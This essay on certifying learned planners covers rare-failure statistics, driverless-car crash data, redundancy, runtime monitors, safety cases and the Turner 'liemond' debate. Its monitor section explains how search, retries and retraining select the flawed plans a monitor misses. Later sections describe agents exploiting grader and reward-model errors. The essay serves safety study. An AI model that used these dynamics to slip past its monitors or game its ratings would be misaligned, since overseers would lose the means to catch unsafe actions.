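Every proof about a plan leaves some risk uncovered, because the equations may be wrong or the list of obstacles incomplete. Only experience can show how often that happens. Engineers who build aircraft and reactors have dealt with such risks for decades. They found that experience accumulates too slowly to measure the risks on its own, so they combine it with other evidence.

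### Failures too rare to test for

The best-known reliability target, from civil aviation, is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the rule for clean tests, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Yet the target isn't absurdly strict, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

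Testing many copies at once doesn't help enough. In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies ran in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

Testers could also repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the flight target allows a failure on only one input in 360 trillion. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet that target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

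Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the count of clean tests has to restart after each repair. For a learned planner, the usual repair is retraining, which can change every weight in the network.

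The one favourable case for testing is a system that makes decisions infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system makes one decision a day, and testers can check each decision in a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years instead of more than a million. A planner that makes a few long plans a day might fit this case if it had a fast simulator, but the certificate would then depend on the assumption that the simulator is accurate.

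### What driverless fleets have shown

Cars have an easier target, because the usual comparison is with human drivers. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that, as a result, nobody may be able to gauge the cars' safety accurately until large numbers of them are on the road.

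That has now started to happen. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
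| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but that isn't enough to show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The published differences imply that Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The national human rate would predict only about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing a lower rate with 95% confidence.

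Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software releases. This is a reasonable way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but it is weaker evidence about the current release, because most of the miles belong to earlier versions or to an unknown mixture of versions. Waymo evaluates the service's record and the safety of a new release separately, and approves each new release by other methods.

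An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favours the driverless cars, by a somewhat smaller margin. They had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, according to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The figure covers crashes that a person would normally report to the police, which researchers identified by reading the reports. According to the full study, *Rise of the machines*, the driverless cars were also unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

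Fleet data have a great advantage over the tests of ordinary actions discussed earlier, because every mile executes plans that the system itself selected, so the data include whatever harm its search does. But a fleet average can hide harm concentrated in particular kinds of places. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026). Neither this one collision nor hundreds of millions of miles on other streets can establish whether the cars drive better or worse than people in such places.

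### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

Bayesian statistics can combine a short test with other evidence. The engineer states a *prior*, meaning how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an engineer who starts out ignorant, a system that has run for $t$ hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another $t$. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the system will probably last a million hours, the engineer must have more or less believed that before the test.

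Such beliefs are hard to justify. If a company's last ten products all met their target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next one will. Even that figure assumes the next product is similar to the others, and software has no accepted measure of similarity. On the Wall task, a normal validation loss would have seemed to justify a favourable prior, but the model was badly wrong.

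In 2011 Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues proposed a more cautious approach, *conservative Bayesian inference*. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, which is far more detail than most engineers can defend. With this approach, the engineer states only the beliefs about the failure rate that they can defend, finds the worst-case prior consistent with those beliefs, and updates that prior on the evidence.

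Suppose past projects support a 90% belief that a fallback controller fails at most once in 10,000 uses. The engineer wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst prior for this claim has two parts:

- It puts 90% on a rate of exactly one in 10,000. This is the highest rate the belief allows, so it gets the least support from clean tests.
- It puts the other 10% on a rate just above one in 1,000. The claim is then false, but only barely, so clean tests do as little as possible to rule it out.

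After $n$ uses without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is at least

$$\frac{0.9\times(1-0.0001)^n}{0.9\times(1-0.0001)^n+0.1\times(1-0.001)^n}$$

This reaches 95% after 830 clean uses and 99% after about 2,700. The ordinary rule, which uses no prior belief, takes about 3,000 and 4,600. (The two results aren't quite the same kind of statement, since one is a probability that the claim is true and the other is a confidence level.)

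The saving comes entirely from the 90% belief. If the engineer could defend only a 50% belief, reaching 95% would take about 3,300 clean uses, more than the ordinary rule requires. The method can increase confidence in a weaker claim, but not in the original one. However many clean uses follow, the probability of a rate below one in 10,000 stays at 90%, because the worst prior for that claim puts the remaining 10% just above one in 10,000, where clean uses are practically as likely.

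### Two channels and a shared cause

Engineers protect against hardware failures by duplicating the hardware. If each of two duplicate channels fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often.

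The same idea applied to software is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions, each of which runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. The chance that the vote goes wrong within an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as about one in 100 if they don't.

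Testing can't establish independence at these levels. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and shared faults cause a joint failure once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failures. A tester who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

At higher failure rates, researchers can test directly whether versions of a program fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 versions of one program, which they ran on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli recount that the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later experiments gave similar results. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that using diverse versions improves reliability, but by much less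 than it would if the versions failed independently.

One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Let $d$ be the share of all possible versions that fail on a given input. For two versions written separately,

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb E[d^2]=(\mathbb E[d])^2+\operatorname{Var}(d)$$

where the average runs over inputs. The first term is what independence predicts, and the second is the price of uneven difficulty. If 1% of inputs defeat a tenth of versions and the rest defeat none, each version fails once in 1,000 on average, but two versions fail together once in 10,000. No team copied another and no component is shared. So redundancy works well only if the failures of different channels don't cluster on the same inputs, and a low failure rate in each channel is no evidence of that.

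Neural networks have correlated errors too. The adversary trained against KataGo is a poor player in general, but it also beat two other strong Go programs in a few percent of games. A second network would have offered some protection, but much less than its strength in ordinary play suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

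### Monitors and fallback controllers

Redundancy can also be asymmetric, pairing the learned planner with something much simpler. A *runtime monitor* checks each plan, or the state of the system, during operation. If the check fails, a fallback controller takes over, for example by braking in a straight line. The planner can then be very complicated, since safety depends on the monitor and the fallback. Road vehicles already use a version of this. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) reports that field implementations often confine learned methods to higher-level tasks such as choosing a manoeuvre, with conventional methods below them as a safeguard.

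The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, it has to step in at least 1.4 metres before an obstacle. On a wet floor, where the robot can brake at only a quarter of that rate, stopping takes 4 metres, so a monitor set to step in at 1.4 metres would act too late.

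How the planner uses the monitor matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. Suppose a planner rates 9,000 candidate plans, 1% of them flawed, and its model rates every flawed plan above every sound one. The monitor never rejects a sound plan and misses one flawed plan in 100, regardless of rating.

If the monitor checks only the planner's final choice, the planner almost always submits a flawed plan. The monitor blocks 99% of these plans, and the fallback takes over. The system fails about 1% of the time, but it achieves very little because the fallback is nearly always in control.

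An engineer might therefore add a large penalty to the cost of every plan that the monitor would block. The search then avoids those plans, and the system gets more done. But the best-rated plans left are the flawed ones that the monitor misses. These make up one candidate in 10,000, and as in the earlier best-of-$N$ calculation, a search over 9,000 candidates selects one of them about 59% of the time.

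The monitor is as accurate as before. When it judged one plan, its errors were harmless in 99 cases out of 100, but the search now goes through thousands of plans and keeps the ones the monitor misjudges. Real cases are less extreme, but success also fell with a longer search when Tian and colleagues added their round-trip check to the planner's cost.

The monitor's verdicts can also influence the search more slowly, through repeated attempts or retraining. A planner that searches again after every rejection will eventually submit a flawed plan that the monitor misses. In the example, three attempts raise the failure rate from 1% to about 3%. If engineers retrain the planner to cause fewer interventions, the training itself becomes a search for plans that the monitor will approve. To keep the monitor independent, engineers must therefore limit how often the planner may try again and what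 it may learn from being blocked, as well as build the monitor from different sensors and equations. A monitor that predicted the agent's final position with the faulty Wall model would have approved the same flawed plans.

### The safety case

A *safety case* puts such pieces together in an argument that connects evidence to a claim about the system. Waymo describes its own as a formal explanation of how a developer determines that its system is safe enough to operate on public roads without a human driver.

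An invented example shows how a sampled bound, a monitor and a proof combine. The claim is that one warehouse robot with a fixed planner collides on at most one trip in 5,000. A collision can happen in two ways: the planner selects a dangerous plan and the monitor misses it, or the monitor steps in and the fallback fails.

| Step | Evidence | Bound | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner selects a dangerous plan | None in 300 random trips | 1% of trips | Trips in service resemble the test trips |
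| Monitor misses it | Caught all 300 dangerous plans in a test collection | 1% of dangerous plans | The planner's own dangerous plans are no harder to catch |
| Fallback fails on a floor with enough grip | Proof that it stops in time from every state where the monitor steps in | Zero | The equations of motion and their error limits are right |
| Floor has less grip than the proof assumes | Enough grip on all of 30,000 measured trips | 1 in 10,000 trips | The floor stays as it was, and the sensors measure grip correctly |

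The first two bounds multiply to one in 10,000. Adding the last gives two in 10,000, which is the claim. Each of the three sampled bounds has 95% confidence, so all three hold at once with at least 85% confidence.

Adding the bounds is safe even if a slippery floor also makes the planner choose worse plans, because the sum covers every way in which either event can occur. The multiplication, however, requires the monitor's miss rate on the dangerous plans that this planner selects. The 300 random trips produced no such plans, so the monitor has to be tested on dangerous plans from other sources, such as older versions of the planner or deliberate attacks. If the planner has learned to avoid the monitor, its remaining dangerous plans may be just the ones that the monitor can't catch, and the 1% would then be useless as an estimate of the miss rate.

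Testing the whole claim directly would take about 15,000 clean trips with the finished robot. The safety case needs only 300, plus floor measurements that any trolley could make before the planner exists. An auditor can also see which step is weakest and ask for better evidence there. That seems to me the main benefit of the format, although a developer can still write down a weak assumption and do nothing to address it.

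Littlewood and Strigini complain that engineers usually combine different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. A proper Bayesian combination would be easier to check, but they expect it to give only somewhat more confidence than the best single piece of evidence. The invented case is consistent with this. Combining evidence saves a lot of testing when the target is one collision in 5,000 trips, but at one in a billion, every bound in the table would need evidence that nobody can collect.

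### Where certification stands in 2026

Aviation never found a way to measure very rare software failures. The one-in-a-billion requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, excludes software faults. Regulators judge software mainly by how its developers wrote and checked it. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's aviation authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on digital flight controls, even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software.

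Under DO-178C, the current standard for airborne software, developers must trace each part of the code to a requirement and test it. For the most critical software, the tests must show that every condition in every decision can affect the outcome. Neural networks fit this standard badly because their weights come from data rather than written requirements and, as with fuzzing, a few tests can exercise all of a network's code without revealing much about its behaviour.

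Aviation bodies are therefore writing separate rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers learned systems that assist or work with people. It addresses supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it doesn't cover a planner trained like MuZero. An older approach, described for aircraft in the standard ASTM F3269, is to certify the monitor and the fallback and assume that the learned part may fail at any time.

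Road transport has gone further in practice with less prior approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in afterwards with investigations and recalls. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. IIHS president David Harkey considers the current data too poor for continuous monitoring if driverless fleets expand on a large scale.

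The road standards do at least cover this kind of failure. ISO 26262 covers hazards from parts that malfunction. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, and a flawed plan is a clear example. UL 4600 calls for a safety case from developers of autonomous vehicles and lists what it should address. It sets no maximum failure rate, so the developer in effect chooses the safety claim as well as the evidence for it.

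None of these documents contains a recognised method for calculating how often a learned planner's search will return a flawed plan. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still lists safe and certifiable planning among the field's open challenges.

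## Must a planner's ratings withstand its own search?

If nobody can calculate how often a search will return a flawed plan, one response is to require that the ratings be right, or at least not far too high, on every plan the strongest available search could find. A certificate would then have to cover all those plans. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this requirement is necessary. If it isn't, a certificate could instead cover how the planner comes up with plans, which might be a smaller task.

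### Diamonds and liemonds

The argument for robust ratings is that a search for the highest rating will tend to end on any bad plan that the value function greatly overrates. In a thought experiment from a 2023 online exchange, engineers train an agent to make diamonds, but its value function gives equally high ratings to imitations called "liemonds". Nobody notices, because the agent has no way to make liemonds during training. Once it can make them, its highest-rated plan is to make liemonds, because the same resources yield far more liemonds than diamonds.

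Engineers could try to train the search to avoid bad plans that the planner rates highly. Defenders of robust ratings compare this to removing needles from a haystack. If training removes all but five of 1,000 such plans, the system is still searching for them, and optimizers are good at finding them. A purely random search would then have to run about 200 times as long for the same chance of finding one, so a faster computer can cancel the gain. Engineers can also weaken the search until it finds none of these plans, but it may then find few good ones.

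Selecting less strictly doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an agent picks a possible future $h$ at random, with a probability that depends on its rating $U(h)$:

$$P(h)\propto e^{U(h)/T}$$

If diamond futures are rated 10 and liemond futures 100, with $T=5$, each liemond future is $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, times as likely as each diamond future. Even if diamond futures are a million times as numerous, the agent makes liemonds more than 98% of the time. Both sides in the exchange agreed that such an agent would need robust ratings, but they disagreed about whether capable agents have to work this way.

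### An agent that does not aim for a high rating

Alex Turner made the main case against requiring a planner's ratings to withstand its own search in a series of essays in 2022. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Turner accepts that an agent that aims to maximize a grader's output over all possible plans will look for plans that fool the grader, and he doesn't expect any grader to withstand this. He concludes that people should stop designing such agents.

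He illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard, while in the other he cares only about what his mother would judge to be hard work. As the second boy gets cleverer, he works out that she overrates any plan that keeps him near the gym teacher, whom she finds attractive. Eventually he discovers a meaningless scribble that would make her give a score of ten million. The first boy has no use for such discoveries, because they wouldn't make him work any harder.

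The first boy also judges plans and sometimes gets them wrong, which Turner does not object to. If someone thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is not maximizing a grader by Turner's definition, because he wants the fun rather than the high score.

Turner describes values as influences on an agent's decisions, strengthened by past rewards, such as a tendency to go for sweets when hungry. These values also influence what the agent thinks about next. An agent that knows it can misjudge plans can predict that searching all possible plans for the highest-rated one would turn up a plan it overrates. An agent that values diamonds therefore has a reason to avoid this search, because the resulting plan would produce few diamonds.

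His supporters apply this to liemonds. An agent that wants diamonds will read about how people make them, visit jewellers and improve its equipment. These steps don't lead to liemonds, which require a different process. The agent would find liemonds mainly by working out what gives its value function the highest output, and it has no reason to do that.

Turner has sketched such a planner in code, warning that the sketch leaves a lot out. The planner starts with an empty plan and generates five possible changes. It accepts the first one that increases the predicted number of diamonds, then repeats until no proposed change helps. Taken literally, this loop could go wrong in the same way as CEM, because it keeps changes that raise the rating and may do so many times. Any protection has to come from which changes the planner proposes and when it decides to stop or switch to another method.

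### Whether good habits of search last

A second example from the exchange shows what such protection depends on. Suppose a network that generates realistic images produces 10,000 of them, and someone keeps the five that a classifier rates most highly as faces. Those five will almost certainly be faces, but adjusting pixels directly to raise the score could produce nonsense that scores even higher.

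The reply was that this is only a weak search. If one generated image in a million fools the classifier, a batch of 10,000 contains one about 1% of the time, and a batch of a million about 63% of the time. This is the best-of-$N$ calculation with a different reference distribution, since $p$ is now the share of fooling plans among those the agent's habits produce. Quantilizers also depend on this share being small. The risk therefore depends on how small $p$ is for a capable agent, and on whether it stays small in new surroundings.

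Turner's critics see no reason why a learned planner would avoid thinking of plans that it rates wrongly. An agent that can think of opening a printing shop can also think of printing counterfeit money, because the two plans share most of their steps. Someone who values saving lives can think of freezing people's heads so that a computer can simulate them later, even if they were never rewarded for anything similar. The critics also doubt that a learned habit of avoiding certain plans would generalize any better than the value function that rates them, since both come from the same training.

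Training may not teach an agent to avoid exploiting errors in its value function. Suppose an agent finds an error and exploits it until people mark the result as bad. In many designs, this feedback corrects only the value function. The agent's tendency to try unusual strategies earned a reward before the correction and gets no penalty afterwards, so the agent may keep it and find the next error.

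Turner's supporters answer that training rewards habits that lead to diamonds all the time but rewards odd tricks only occasionally, so the tricks lose influence. They add that if no liemond ever appeared in training, training can't have rewarded a habit of making them.

That second reply doesn't cover errors that came up in training. If the value function rates blue diamonds too highly, training strengthens whatever behavior leads to blue diamonds, and an agent that later finds blue paint may start painting diamonds. Habits should therefore protect best against errors far from anything in training and worst against errors that training has already rewarded.

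### Would a more cautious planner be competitive?

Even if Turner is right about such agents, developers may prefer maximizers. One critic argued that an agent that doesn't at least come close to maximizing would lose to one that does in a fair economic contest.

Turner thinks it is a mistake to require a planner's ratings to withstand its own search. A full maximizer uses computing power to find plans that it would overrate, then needs more to avoid being misled by them. No practical agent considers every plan, and people usually consider only two or three when they go shopping. Another participant added that predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that choosing the plan with the highest predicted value mostly selects for noise.

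Recent results give this side some support. According to *IMWM* (2026), a planner that learned which plans to propose did better than CEM with the same limited budget, even when CEM had the exact dynamics instead of a learned model. CEM's remaining failures came from not finding good plans, so better search helped more than better predictions. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that looking only two moves ahead during training was enough to learn a reasonable policy even in Sokoban and Go.

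But a planner that searches little would probably do worse at tasks that require precision. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero more time to search, its play improved much more in Go than in the video game Ms. Pacman.

People are also a worrying precedent, because they can reflect on their own judgement but still join cults and adopt destructive ideologies. Turner replies that other people have usually shaped these ideas to be persuasive, so the victims did not find them by their own search. His critic thinks many of the ideas come from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI that did the work of a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, which would give it many more chances than any one person has to be misled by its own search.

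### Who decides what counts as a flaw?

The agent in Turner's argument avoids plans that would fool it by its own standard. His critics object that this leaves out the designer's standard. If the agent's concept of a diamond includes liemonds, which the designer would not count as diamonds, then making them is not a mistake by the agent's standard. It might sensibly refuse to simulate a hostile superintelligence that could manipulate it, and still make liemonds.

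On this view, both designs risk relying on an idea of a diamond that differs from the designer's, whether that idea is the grader's or, in the design without a grader, the agent's own.

Turner answers that values don't have to match exactly. Two people with unlimited ability, one who loves pink diamonds and one who loves white ones, would both make diamonds. An agent that cares only about a judge's estimate of the number of diamonds won't make any, because deceiving the judge is easier. His supporters add that an agent with a vague concept of diamonds can investigate what the word refers to, and most of what it learns will be about real diamonds.

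A plan can be flawed in two ways. On the Wall task, the world model predicts the wrong final position. Any agent that cares where it ends up has a reason to avoid such plans, so Turner's argument applies. In the liemond case, the world model may correctly predict that the agent will end up with a heap of liemonds, but the value function rates that heap wrongly. The agent has no reason of its own to correct this. A certificate has to cover both kinds of flaw because it uses the designer's standard.

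Another criticism is that Turner's approach also depends on accurate grading, but earlier, during training. Someone has to decide which behaviour to reward, and if the judges reward plans that merely look good, the agent learns the wrong values. Turner replies that the judges have to be right only about what the agent does in training, which is a tiny part of everything it could think of. This makes the judges' task easier, but less so if the agent's plans become too complicated for them to assess.

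### Training is also a search

A system that doesn't maximize anything when it acts may still have been trained by a process that does. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises this concern. The essay is from FAR.AI, a nonprofit whose researchers took part in the attacks on KataGo. Many proposals for making an AI system do what people intend use a helper model to train or check it, such as a reward model that stands in for a human judge. Training changes the main system in whatever way raises the score the helper gives it, so training can exploit the helper's errors even if the main system has no such aim.

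The essay gives subjective estimates of this risk for several ways of using a helper:

| Role of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provides the reward during training | Medium | High | High |
| Helps people judge work they can't assess alone, for example through debates between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Learns by imitation from recorded examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
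| Learns by imitation, then answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Audits the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is among the safest options, but it reaches only about human performance. The method that uses copies of the model is meant to go further. It is the closest of the five to Turner's reflective agent, because the model has an incentive not to ask its copies questions that would make them fail. But the model also has good information about its own weaknesses, and a single bad answer could spread through all the reasoning that depends on it.

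In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would make AI systems adequately robust before transformative AI arrived, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. Its standard for adequate robustness was lenient, since it allowed errors that nobody could exploit to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI therefore preferred to look for training methods that still work when the helper systems they rely on are vulnerable.

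One objection is that if people keep correcting a reward model during training, it has to be right only about the outputs the system currently produces. Poor robustness would then mainly mean that more human ratings are needed. In its essay, FAR.AI accepts that such corrections help but warns that the system may exploit new errors faster than people can correct them. If the corrections don't generalize, people might have to label most of the errors one at a time.

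### What existing planners show

The round-trip measurements support part of each view. Tian and colleagues could compare a failing plan with the successful one it replaced in 82 cases on Wall and Cube. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost in every case, so the search gave up working plans because it was maximizing the planner's ratings. But six of their thirteen combinations lost few or none of the problems they had solved, so a planner that maximizes its ratings can be fairly safe in practice without any proof that those ratings are robust.

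Several other results bear on whether the way a planner searches can protect it from errors in its ratings. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed how CEM samples plans but kept the same world model, cost and number of candidates. In the PushT training data, the actions within each block of five are similar, but ordinary CEM draws each action independently, so its candidate plans are jittery. The new version draws one action per block and repeats it throughout the block.

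This version succeeded more often in all nine combinations of model and task. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55% of the original failures were due to the search rather than forced by the model (at least 38%, with 95% confidence).

Plans that resemble past behaviour worked better, but this seems to be mainly because the new version explored larger movements and so found good plans that the old search missed, and less because it avoided overrated ones. The gain disappeared when the new version started with block averages that varied as little as they do in ordinary CEM. The result is therefore weaker evidence for Turner's side than it first appears. Repeating actions can also be safe with one search method and unsafe with another. It made results on PushT worse with a method that executes a single sampled plan, where 35% of the movements over a block went outside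 the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% under CEM.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) gives more direct evidence by comparing searches guided by MuZero's learned policy with searches that treat all moves as equally promising. Removing the guidance generally did more harm with the learned model than with the true one, and running more simulations didn't quickly make up for it. The paper suggests that the policy keeps the search away from actions for which the model is inaccurate. But the policy had learned in the same environment, so this doesn't test whether the protection would last in a new one.

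Ratings still matter when a planner has learned to propose good actions. In *pico-WAM* (2026), a search that restarted from a learned policy scored 78% on coverage, compared with 51% for one with a warm start, which normally means continuing from an earlier plan. In a separate comparison, replacing the planner's learned scores with exact ones while keeping its learned proposals raised coverage from 72% to 82%.

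All of these planners choose mainly by rating, even when a learned policy makes the proposals. None of them can assess how reliable its own ratings are and adjust its search accordingly, an ability Turner's argument depends on.

### An experiment that could separate the views

A direct test would build the liemond case in a simulator. The experimenters train an agent to make diamonds in a workshop where imitations are impossible, and check that its value function would rate a cheap imitation as highly as a diamond. They then add the materials for imitations and compare three planners with the same world model, value function and computing budget:

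- The first maximizes the rating over all plans, as CEM tries to.
- The second draws plans from learned habits and picks the best-rated one.
- The third has the same habits but can also predict how far its ratings can be trusted under different ways of searching, and can choose how to search and when to stop. A language model that writes and criticizes its own plans could play this part.

The experimenters raise the budget in stages, from ten candidate plans to a million. After every stage they execute each planner's current choice, as Tian and colleagues did, and record how often the planner makes imitation diamonds and how many real ones it produces. Comparing the second planner with the third separates the effect of habits from the effect of reflection.

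If ratings have to be robust, all three planners should make more imitation diamonds as the budget grows, though the third may do so last. If Turner is right, the third planner should rarely make imitations at any budget, while its output of real diamonds keeps rising. The third planner might also avoid imitations only by stopping early, and so make few diamonds. The objection about competitiveness would then stand.

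Two variations of the experiment would help test the dispute. In the first, the imitations crumble after a day and the value function rates crumbled stones low, so the agent has its own reason to avoid them. In the second, the imitations last and the value function never distinguishes them from diamonds. If Turner's argument about self-knowledge is right, self-knowledge will protect the agent only in the first variation, and any protection in the second would have to come from habits. The experimenters could also vary how many steps diamonds and imitations have in common, to test the claim that an agent able to think of a printing shop will also think of counterfeiting.

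The trend across budgets would matter more than the rate at any one budget, because the dispute is about searches much larger than anyone can test.
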